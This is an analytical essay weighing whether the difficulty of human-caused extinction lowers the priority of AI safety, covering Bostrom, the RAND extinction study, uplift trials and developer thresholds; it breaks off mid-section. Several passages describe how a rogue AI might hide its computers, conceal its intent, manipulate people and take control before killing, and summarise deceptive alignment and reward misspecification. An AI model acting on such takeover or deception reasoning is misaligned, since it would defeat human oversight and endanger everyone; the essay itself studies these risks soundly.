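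Bostrom explains how technology affects the temptation to strike first. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had weapons that could survive a first strike, especially those on submarines, so neither could expect to attack without being hit in return. If submarines had been easy to track, mutual fear might have led to an all-out war that neither side wanted. War planners at the time also largely ignored nuclear winter, so a leader might have ordered an attack without realising what it would do to harvests at home. It's much harder to see how such a war would kill everyone than how it could start.

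Climate change requires even less intent. Many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, and none of them could cause the disaster alone. Bostrom imagines an action that saves people money but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's population. Almost everyone has this motive, but it is doubtful whether the harm could be large enough. Bostrom's example of a climate threat on that scale is warming of 15 or 20 °C.

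Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that even a biological attack with limited aims might lead governments to restrict research so heavily that scientists could not cope with a later pandemic. Such an attack would take far less capability than killing everyone directly, but it would lead to extinction only if a second catastrophe struck while the world was unprepared.

Of these routes, a biological accident best supports premise 2. It requires only ordinary motives, and the harm could in principle spread everywhere. But it also requires an organism that no one has publicly shown to exist.

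### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom considers what would happen if the means of mass destruction became widely available. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would help to destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

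In the "easy nukes" thought experiment, civilisation could end without anyone wanting it to, if hundreds of people each destroyed one city out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or even curiosity. Bostrom argues that people are so varied that, for almost any terrible action, a small fraction would choose it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by any punishment, which would be more than 8,200 people today.

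This supports a claim about devastation, not extinction, so it isn't strong support for the argument against prioritising AI safety. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global GDP lasting over a decade. Nearly 7 billion people could survive such a catastrophe. His figure of one in a million is a judgement, not a measurement, and some of the people he describes would have no reason to want extinction. An extortionist, for example, needs survivors who can pay. The hypothesis is also about technologies that people might invent, and Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

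He does show that if anyone could cause a catastrophe, it would be very hard to make the world safe by changing people's motives. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. If a single attacker were enough, cutting the number of would-be attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would make almost no difference.

### Many actors, each with a small chance

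Suppose that N actors have the means to cause extinction, and each has a chance p of doing so in a given year. The chance that a particular actor doesn't is 1 − p. If the actors are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at one in a million, the results are:

| Capable actors (N) | Chance of extinction in a year | Chance over a century |
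|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 2,755 | 0.28% | 24% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.99% |
| 180,000 | 16.5% | over 99.99% |

Two of these numbers come from *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), which applies the same arithmetic to a plague that ends civilisation. About 180,000 people wrote five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating such a plague, civilisation's median lifespan would be 3.8 years. If an attack also takes a lot of money, there might be only 2,755 capable actors, and with the same odds the median would be 251 years. But if just one of the 2,755 had a 15% chance per year, that actor would account for nearly all of the risk, and the median would fall to 4.2 years.

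Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built a model with one parameter for how many people could use biotechnology to destroy civilisation and another for their psychology and society. It predicts that human civilisation will last a median of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about people. The same arithmetic applies to accidents. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a 1% chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button by mistake, which gives a 99% chance of disaster per decade.

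All these calculations assume that the actors have the means. Knowing genetic techniques is very different from being able to kill everyone, and if none of the 180,000 scientists can do that today, their p is zero.

The formula also assumes that the actors are independent. If they are not, the true figure could be much lower than the table's 9.5% but hardly any higher, because the chance that at least one of them succeeds can never exceed N times p, which is 10% for 100,000 actors.

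One reason to expect a lower figure is that all the actors face the same biology. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pathogen capable of killing everyone is possible at all. If it is, each of the 100,000 actors has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing extinction with it, and if it isn't, they have no chance. Each actor's average chance is still one in a million. But the chance of extinction is about 1% this year and still about 1% over a century, instead of near certainty, because further attempts make no difference if the pathogen is impossible.

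The century column also assumes that each year's risk is independent of the others. Suppose instead that one person in a million has a lifelong omnicidal motive, and that the same 100,000 people have the means throughout the century. There is then a 9.5% chance that the group includes such a person, and that chance does not recur each year unless new people keep gaining access.

One attempt can also make later ones more likely. Bostrom notes that after one such attack, everyone would know it was possible, and more people might think of trying it. A failed attempt could also give people the idea, though it might lead governments to tighten security.

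### What survival so far shows

People have had nuclear weapons since 1945 without going extinct, which is some evidence about the risk. Laplace's rule of succession, which Shlegeris used for nuclear war, also gives an estimate for human-caused extinction. After n years without it, the estimated chance in the next year is 1/(n + 2). For 81 years, that is 1/83, or about 1.2%.

Over the next century, Laplace's rule gives a 100/182, or 55%, chance of extinction, far above Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. The figure is so high largely because of the prior, the estimate made before looking at the evidence. The rule treats every yearly chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so in 1945 it would have given a 50% chance of extinction within a year. If we start instead from an average yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 (using a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9,999), 81 years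 of survival lower the estimate only to 1 in 10,081.

The estimate also depends on the starting date. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years without killing themselves off, and counting from then gives about a 0.0003% chance that they will do so in the next year. That figure is misleading, because for nearly all of that time nobody had a weapon that could threaten the whole species. Counting from 1945 has a similar problem, because biotechnology was primitive for much of the period since then and few actors had the means to do great harm. If many more gain those means, the past record will be a poor guide to the new risk.

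Humanity's survival since 1945 is evidence against very high estimates of extinction risk. If the yearly risk had been 5%, the chance of surviving these 81 years would have been only 1.6%. That chance would have been 92% at a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and 99.99% at 1 in a million. Survival is therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two lower rates, although 1 in 1,000 a year amounts to 9.5% over a century and 1 in a million to 0.01%.

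Even this evidence may be weaker than it looks, because nobody observes their own extinction. Imagine 1,000 planets that each face a 5% risk of extinction per year. After 81 years, about 16 would still have inhabitants, all of whom would see a perfect record of survival. One might conclude that they can't learn anything about the risk from that record.

One could reply by supposing that there are also 1,000 planets where the risk is negligible, so almost all of them still have inhabitants. A survivor who didn't know which kind of planet they lived on should then be about 98% confident that it was a safe one. Whether this reply works for us depends on whether we should reason as though we were picked at random from the survivors of many possible worlds, which is disputed in anthropics.

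Disasters that leave plenty of survivors are much less affected by this problem. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and people would be around to remember if somebody had. But Bostrom reports that historians studying Cold War archives have found many incidents that seem to have brought the world close to nuclear war. Scholars disagree about how close. Near misses like these are better evidence than survival alone, but they mostly bear on the chance of nuclear war, not of extinction.

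## If extinction is hard for humans, is it also hard for AI?

Most of what makes it hard for people to kill everyone would also make it hard for an AI. A hostile AI that used a pathogen would face the same biological constraints as a terrorist, and would find survivors on remote islands just as hard to reach. But if a few people could kill everyone with equipment that exists today, so could an AI that obtained the equipment or hired the people. Learning that extinction is easy should therefore raise our estimates of both risks, and AI would drop in priority only if the estimate for humans rose by more.

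In an online discussion of AI misuse, one participant argued that if catastrophes are hard to cause, we should worry less about both people who misuse AI and rogue AIs (systems acting outside human control) that suddenly kill everyone, and relatively more about arms races and entrenched dictatorships. Another participant agreed about sudden extinction but found the argument less reassuring about rogue AI overall. A rogue AI could pursue a plan for months and supply all the skill itself, whereas a person misusing an AI has to do whatever the AI can't, without getting caught. People who noticed a rogue AI might also be unable to stop it, because it had hidden its computers or because shutting down the internet would do too much damage. A rogue AI could also take over without causing a sudden catastrophe.

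How far the objection goes depends on how much of the human difficulty an AI would share.

### The RAND study

In May 2025 the think tank RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

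The team thought some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

The team was less sure about pathogens. It judged that people or an AI probably could design pathogens that kill nearly everyone they infect, which is far more pessimistic than the 1% chance that the reviewer of *The Precipice* gave such a pathogen. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and an AI would have to find and kill them separately. The team could not tell whether extinction was likely in this case, but could not rule it out.

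They thought an AI that only sped up ordinary warming would not cause extinction, since people would move, to the poles if necessary. Deliberate warming could, because industry can already make, in bulk, some greenhouse gases that are much more potent than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the authors called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear what AI would contribute.

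That finding supports premise 1 better than anything in the literature on nuclear war, because it concerns technology that already exists. Vermeer concludes that humans don't need AI's help to destroy themselves. But this method would take hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas, and the factories would have to go unnoticed by international monitors or be left running. A government that did this would also make its own country uninhabitable. So a large industrial state might have the means in principle, but the chance that one uses them in any given year is very low.

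According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. the objective of killing everyone;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

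A human group would also need the first three, and would have to stay alive long enough to deal with the last survivors. The list therefore mostly describes what any attacker needs, and doesn't show whether an AI would be better or worse than people at meeting each requirement. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that meets all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The RAND report also concludes that none of its three cases would plausibly end in extinction unless an actor was aiming for it. At least in those cases, this counts against humans or AI causing extinction by accident. It doesn't rule out a deliberate attack by an AI that aims for extinction because of a mistake in its training.

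Vermeer still favours investing in AI safety research, although he opposes halting AI development. He thinks even people who doubt that AI could cause extinction have reason to support this research, because it also reduces smaller and more certain harms.

### Taking control first

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory thinks the RAND team asked the wrong question. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), he argues that people who seize power by force seldom start by killing all their subjects. Instead, they show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. His example is the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, about 0.013%, and led the country to surrender. At the same ratio, the world would surrender after roughly a million deaths.

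Barten argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and as slowly as it liked. It might not need much force to get there, since it could manipulate what people believe or pay them to do the necessary work.

Readers were divided. One said the post would have benefited from a concrete example. Another objected that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, so Barten ought to name a strategy the RAND team had missed. The same reader thought Barten had changed the question, because RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could kill everyone, and losing control of the world does not make nuclear weapons any deadlier. Barten answered that a ruler can order some of its subjects to kill others or to build weapons under a false pretext, that past genocides needed little technology, and that an AI in secure control would have no need to hurry.

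Barten does change the question, but the change is worth making. Estimates of survival after a catastrophe assume that survivors can hide, farm and rebuild. People living under a hostile AI with lasting control might not be able to do any of those things. However, his argument depends on a global takeover, which is also difficult and which no person or state has managed.

The Rotterdam comparison makes that second task look easier than it probably is. A much stronger army had already invaded the Netherlands, and most Dutch people could expect to survive an occupation. People who believed an AI intended to kill them all would have little reason to surrender, so the AI would have to hide that intention or form it after they surrendered. Barten acknowledges that such scenarios are speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove them.

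### Carrying on after a collapse

The clearest advantage an AI might have over human attackers is that it could keep operating after society collapsed. A terrorist group that killed 99% of people would probably lose many of its own members, along with its supplies and communications. An AI with its own power stations, factories and robots would not depend on the people it had killed. This could matter a great deal because the attacker would still have to find the scattered survivors, who are the hardest people to reach.

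At present, humans are better able than AI to survive a collapse of infrastructure. A subsistence farmer could outlast the electricity grid, but a data centre could not. The RAND report predicts that the infrastructure AI depends on would shut down during a sufficiently deadly pandemic.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued against treating extinction by AI as a global priority, largely because AI depends on people. They wrote that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsumption, or by changing the environment the other needs, and argued that none of these applied to AI as it stood. People supply AI's energy, raw materials and chips, so a superintelligent AI would presumably see that it needed them and try to keep them alive. It could not physically hunt anyone, and its effect on the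 climate would depend on how many data centres and power plants people chose to build.

To become independent, an AI would need fully automated mining, shipping, chip-making, construction and power generation. Richards and colleagues thought this would take a long time because robotics was advancing more slowly than software. Each step would also be a "checkpoint" where people could notice the danger and intervene. They did not think extinction by AI was impossible, and they supported some research on it.

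One published reply accepts that AI cannot yet sustain itself but doubts that people would use the checkpoints. Countries have economic and military reasons to hand over more of their infrastructure to AI, since a rival might do it first. The reply also points out that an AI that still needed people might keep them alive without leaving them in charge. An AI that later became self-sufficient could want land or energy for purposes that conflict with human life.

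The dependence argument is convincing against an early attack, because an AI that killed its maintainers this year would also destroy itself. It is much less convincing against an AI that can wait, since dependence gives it a reason to help build the automated economy first. Dependence also protects people only if the AI understands that it needs them and wants to keep running.

A self-sufficient AI might not have to kill everyone quickly. A participant in another forum debate imagined an AI that controls 0.1% of the world's resources and destroys 99.95% of its adversaries. If their resources shrink in proportion and the AI keeps its own, it ends up with about twice as much as the survivors combined. It could then grow faster than they do and deal with them later. The last 0.05% would therefore be less of a barrier for the AI than for a human attacker, but the AI would still have to destroy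 the first 99.95% without losing its own machines.

### Coordination and defence

That debate took place in the comments on Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). Barak thought it would be extremely hard to make humanity extinct. Readers pressed him on mirror bacteria, and the discussion shifted to how many defenders it takes to stop each attacker.

Barak, who said he was no expert in biology, suggested that if defenders preparing for such attacks had the intelligence of 5,000 biologists and the attacker had that of 50, the defenders would have a good chance. His critic thought that even 5,000 might be too few to keep deaths from this particular threat below 30%, which would give attackers an advantage of well over 100 to 1. A third participant expected the organism to be too hard to make, and thought people would eventually find a way to counter it.

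They also disagreed about how quickly an attack gets harder as it approaches extinction. Barak guessed that killing 99% of people might be ten times as hard as killing 90%, or more, while his critic guessed about twice as hard. Going from 90% to 99.9999% means cutting the number of survivors tenfold five times. If each cut makes the attack ten times as hard, the total increase in difficulty is 100,000-fold, but if each cut only doubles the difficulty, the increase is 32-fold. Neither of them claimed that the ratio stays the same all the way, and the critic explicitly doubted it. Still, Barak's view gives much more reason to expect survivors.

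Coordination is one of the main obstacles for human groups, and it might be easier for an AI. Kallenborn and Ackerman think omnicidal groups are rare partly because all the members would usually have to share an extreme motive. Copies of one AI might share a goal from the start, and they could divide up the work without recruiting anyone who might go to the police.

But copies that start out identical might not keep the same goals once they have different tasks and experiences, and an AI without robots would still have to recruit people. The defenders might also have AIs. Barak's critic agreed that people could plausibly win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than humans, depending on which AIs they could trust to fight on their side. Coordination therefore gives AIs an advantage over a small terrorist group, but it's less clear that it would give them one over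 governments with trustworthy AIs of their own.

### Sharing the planet, and new technology

Human attackers breathe the same air and catch the same diseases as their victims, so the methods most likely to cause extinction are also the most likely to kill the attackers. This would not be true of a self-sufficient AI. It might lose nothing if every crop failed, although it would still need to keep its machines cool and in repair.

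Most states and apocalyptic groups want to survive, which rules out many methods of causing extinction. An AI that didn't need a living planet would lack that reason for restraint. This difference affects motive more than ability, and it wouldn't in itself give the AI a reason to kill everyone. The AI might prefer to trade with people, or find that killing the last of them wasn't worth the effort. Several people who worry about AI takeover doubt that a victorious AI would kill every human.

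The last claimed difference is that an AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of. Barten objects that the RAND report gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. He argues that choosing those three amounts to predicting the plans of something far more intelligent than its opponents.

A study of three methods can't show that no other method would work. But the same could be said of almost any threat, and assuming that an AI "would think of something" doesn't help us tell an AI that could cause extinction from one that couldn't. Even a very intelligent AI would need materials, factories and tests. And if an AI did discover an easy way to cause extinction, people might learn to use the discovery too, or to defend against it.

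I would expect new technology to matter most if AI progress is so fast that one system gets decades ahead of everyone else.

 In that case, estimates based on what people can do today would say little about what the AI could do.

### An AI that imitates people

By contrast, an AI that has learned only to copy human behaviour would probably not cause extinction, even if it were very advanced, according to *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025). No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An advanced imitator should copy people well, so it would be unlikely to take control and then let everyone die.

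Cohen and Hutter also rebut six arguments for the opposite view. In most of these, part of the system develops its own goal and takes over the rest. Yudkowsky, for example, argues that accurate prediction requires the system to choose what to pay attention to, and that the part that makes this choice might realise it could predict better if it first took over the world. They reply that during training, this part's choices have only affected a calculation inside a computer. The simplest explanation of that experience doesn't include any power over the outside world, so the part would have no reason to consider using such power.

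In Krueger's version, an imitator might learn "do this as well as possible" instead of "do this as a human would" because the first rule is simpler. The best way to achieve many goals could involve taking control of everything. Cohen and Hutter answer that no human has ever behaved optimally in that sense, so the first rule would fit the training data badly.

Another argument, which they attribute to Branwen, is that an imitator might come to believe it is a character in a story about a superintelligence that destroys humanity, and then continue the story. They reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an accurate imitation of one would produce a story about a takeover rather than a working plan.

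The best-known of the six is deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A goal-directed part of the system behaves well during training so that training won't change its goals, then pursues them once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator's training gives this part no reason to believe in a future beyond the next update. They also doubt that it could protect itself, because another part of the network would have to work out what a human would do. The deceptive part would then only approve the answer, and training would tend to put its parameters to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive.

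After Grilo (2024) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter accepted its conclusion but not its main argument. The commenter wrote that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, which is very little evidence of what people would do if they could. A defender of the paper replied that most people have little use for vast wealth, usually gain power gradually, and would have nobody left to praise them after extinction. The commenter agreed that few people would want everyone dead, but thought many would take enormous wealth without others' consent if they could get away with it. On this view, an AI that imitates humans is safe mainly because it would lack godlike powers.

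The commenter seems right about control, though the paper needs less than that to show that extinction is unlikely. An imitator might copy one of the rare people who want everyone dead, but a faithful copy would also have that person's limited abilities. The shared-difficulty objection is therefore close to correct for pure imitators. If it's hard for people to cause extinction, it should be nearly as hard for a good copy of a person, apart from the copy's advantages in speed and numbers.

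Today's leading systems are not pure imitators. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents, meaning systems trained to earn rewards. Developers start with a model that only predicts, then reward it for the results they want and penalise it for moving too far from its original predictions. If the reward differs even rarely from what the designers want, the resulting behaviour can be very bad. The penalty is meant to prevent this, but Cohen and colleagues argue that it can fail. The reassurance about imitators therefore doesn't carry over to these systems.

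### Chances of trying and succeeding

The disagreement becomes clearer if we separate the chance that someone tries to cause extinction from the chance that the attempt succeeds. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* uses a similar split: if an AI is able to disempower humanity and tries to, then it will. With probabilities in place of certainties,

risk = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds.

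Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI kills everyone, and that some people's figures for "doom" cover only extinction while others' include lesser disasters. The numbers below are invented and cover only the risk of extinction over a fixed period, such as a century.

| World | Attacker | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Risk |
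|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is hard | Humans | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Extinction is hard | AI | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Extinction is easy | Humans | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Extinction is easy | AI | 10% | 60% | 6% |

The risk from AI is twice as high in the easy world as in the hard one, but it is only 3 times the human risk instead of 30 times. Someone who cares about the absolute danger from AI should therefore be more worried in the easy world, even though AI stands out less from other threats there.

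In both worlds, an AI is twice as likely as humans to attempt extinction. In the hard world, its attempt is also 15 times as likely to succeed, so AI is 2 × 15 = 30 times as large a risk. In the easy world, its attempt is only 1.5 times as likely to succeed, which makes AI 3 times as large a risk. If extinction became so easy that every attempt succeeded, AI would still be twice as large a risk because it would still be twice as likely to try. Making extinction easier could make humans the larger risk here only if their attempts became more likely to succeed than an AI's.

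The 30% chance that an AI's attempt succeeds in the hard world depends on the differences between AI and human attackers. If those differences made no difference to the outcome, an AI's attempt would have the same 2% chance as a human one. The risk from AI in the hard world would then be only 0.2%, and AI would be twice as dangerous as humans in both worlds. A sceptic like Richards can therefore accept that extinction is hard for humans and still deny that AI is 30 times as dangerous, by arguing that extinction would be just as hard for AI.

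Humans do become the larger risk if their attempts also become more common. With a 20% chance of a human attempt in the easy world, the human risk is 20% × 40% = 8%, compared with 6% for AI. The two risks are equal when the chance of a human attempt is 15%, three times the original figure. Attempts could become this common if easier methods put extinction within reach of many more people. But an AI might also be more likely to try if it expected to succeed. If its chance of an attempt doubled to 20%, its risk would be 12%, again higher than the human risk.

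## How should we count people who use AI to cause a catastrophe?

To compare the risk from humans with the risk from AI, we have to assign each catastrophe to one or the other. But suppose a terrorist group used an AI to make a pathogen it couldn't have made alone, and everyone died. The group would have had the motive, but it would have relied on the AI for part of the capability. A biosecurity researcher could reasonably call this a biological risk, and an AI safety researcher could reasonably call it an AI risk.

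### Sorting by intent

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. They ask whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. This gives five categories, each with a fictional scenario:

- Nobody: machines come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farms because they are more profitable, and people starve.
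- States: governments give drones automatic rules for retaliation, and a border violation escalates into a global war.
- Institutions: a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip.
- Individuals: small groups who want everyone dead plan and carry out an attack with AI's help.
- AI: systems that no longer need people to run their economy use them as raw material.

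An event that fits several categories goes into the first of them. If a terrorist group and its AI both aimed to kill everyone, the event would count under individuals. The last category contains only cases where no human intended to kill, so treating it as the whole of AI risk would leave out every case of misuse (people deliberately using AI to do harm).

Critch and Tsimerman also count an event as intentional if somebody meant to kill only some people but almost everyone died as a result. The states and the company in their scenarios want to win a conflict, not to end humanity, so they would not meet Torres's test for omnicidal actors.

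The scenarios are meant to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. They have no probabilities attached, and "almost all" includes outcomes with enough survivors to rebuild, so the taxonomy is more useful for sorting risks than for estimating them.

### When AI supplies the missing capability

Keeping AI out of the wrong hands could prevent extinction if people could kill everyone with AI but not without it. It would achieve much less if they could already kill everyone on their own. The difficulty of causing extinction without AI can therefore be a reason to give AI safeguards more priority.

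Suppose there is a 5% chance that some group tries to cause extinction this century. If extinction is hard, an attempt might have a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 20% chance with it. AI then raises the risk from 0.005% to 1%, and safeguards that denied the group any help from AI would remove nearly all of that risk. If extinction is easy, an attempt might have a 60% chance of success without AI and a 70% chance with it. AI then raises the risk from 3% to 3.5%, and the same safeguards would remove only a seventh of it.

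This depends on why extinction is hard. An AI might supply knowledge or skill that attackers lack, but it can't help them make a pathogen that kills everyone if no such pathogen is possible. AI could also help defenders develop vaccines, or tempt more people to attempt an attack, and the example ignores both effects.

### What trials have found

Uplift is how much using AI increases a person's ability to do a task. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by a co-author of the largest laboratory trial of uplift so far, explains why a trial was needed. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work successfully.

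*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus.

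Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with internet only (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds because the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also tended to get further through the procedures.

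Language models seem to help more with biology tasks on a computer than with work in a laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review suggests that people with some university training in biology might benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

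The Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that uplift will come first for experts, and that this matters more for existential risk than uplift for novices. An expert with a small gap in skill may need much less help than a novice who has to learn everything. If so, trials with novices could miss the people who matter most.

Newer trials leave the question open. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, who planned hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks using either the model or ordinary internet search. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones had AI help.

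Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an earlier plan. They found material uplift only for radiological weapons, and it no longer exceeded the threshold after the developers added safeguards. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are expert guesses about what would have worked.

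Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an even newer trial, which compared Beam with a rival model, Kimi K3, on a biological planning exercise. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped novices. But the trial was small, one participant's result was a large outlier, and it involved no laboratory work.

RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* is more pessimistic. It argues that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons, based on the quality of the guidance they give. But Hong and colleagues' results suggest that good guidance often doesn't lead to success, at least for novices using models from mid-2025. Neither source shows what an expert could do in a laboratory with a model from late 2026.

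### The developers' thresholds

AI companies also judge whether their models exceed thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type.

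As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, because it says it is difficult to be fully confident either way. It concludes that the model does not reach CB-2. With safeguards in place, it considers the catastrophic risk from CB-1 "low, but still not negligible". Anthropic also treats the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

The CB-2 judgement relies heavily on expert opinion. Biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Testers found that it rarely produced new ideas and that it made mistakes only a knowledgeable user would catch. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but criticises Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts and for not asking third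 parties to check the result.

A model below CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, could still make an expert attacker considerably more dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the article, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors, but says they don't meet the new threshold.

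### From uplift to extinction

None of these results gives a probability of extinction. The attacks in Gupta and colleagues' study aimed to cause at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear case, to transfer nuclear material. Hong and colleagues tested separate laboratory tasks and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Someone who completed all the tasks would still be very far from killing more than 99.9999% of people. The CB-2 threshold is more relevant because extinction would probably require a new kind of weapon, but most new weapons that could cause a catastrophe would leave billions of survivors.

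A given increase in ability also does not raise the risk by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Hong trial with only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That estimate is for outbreaks, nearly all of which would end long before they threatened humanity.

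Trials also can't measure motive, because the participants are volunteers. Real misuse gives a little evidence. WDBO, a news outlet, reports that Anthropic found unnamed actors trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. This suggests that some people might want such weapons, but not that any of them want to kill everyone.

### Could biology be half of AI risk?

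The forum post *AI bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk, right* estimates how much of AI risk comes from AI helping to cause a biological catastrophe. Metaculus forecasts for the possible causes of a global catastrophe added up to 132%, and the author treated the extra 32 points as a rough measure of how much the causes overlap. Biological causes accounted for 27 of the 132 points. The author guessed that AI might be involved in about half of this biological risk, which would make almost half of the AI risk biological.

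The author found that figure suspiciously high, and the method is weak because different people answered different questions. The forecasts could therefore add up to more than 100% without any overlap.

The commenter titotal thought the overlap was nearly 100% in the near and medium term, because biology seemed to be the only way an AI would have a decent chance of causing extinction. Titotal had looked into molecular nanotechnology, a common alternative, and thought it was at least 60 years away. This view assumes that AI won't rapidly improve itself to far beyond human abilities.

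David Manheim, who works on biological risk, disagreed. He expected AI to help sophisticated attackers, but thought there were few of them and that the same technology would speed up defences. He doubted that anyone could design a disease that would kill everyone while people were trying to stop it. He thought biology would be only one of many possible routes to catastrophe with much more powerful AI, so blocking that route would not make humanity safe.

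Manheim found it plausible that a determined adversary with tremendous resources could cause extinction by combining biology with disinformation and other AI-enabled attacks, but unclear that any such adversary exists. It would have to be a large organisation or a major government willing to spend a decade and billions of dollars on killing everyone, and able to do so undetected. The record of omnicidal groups supports his doubt. But advanced AI could weaken this reassurance by doing the work that now requires a large organisation.

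Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Titotal's estimate covers any AI attack that uses biology, including one by a rogue AI. Another commenter wanted to separate misuse from misalignment, and suggested that cases where people use AI to make a pathogen might count as biological risk. Two people could therefore agree about every scenario and still give very different figures for the overlap between AI risk and biological risk.

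### Booking the same risk twice

Suppose that there is a 2% chance that people cause extinction with a pathogen and no help from AI, a 2.5% chance that an AI causes extinction without any human intending it, and a 1% chance that people do it with a pathogen that AI helped them make. These numbers are invented, and at most one of the three events can happen. The ranking depends on where we put the last 1%:

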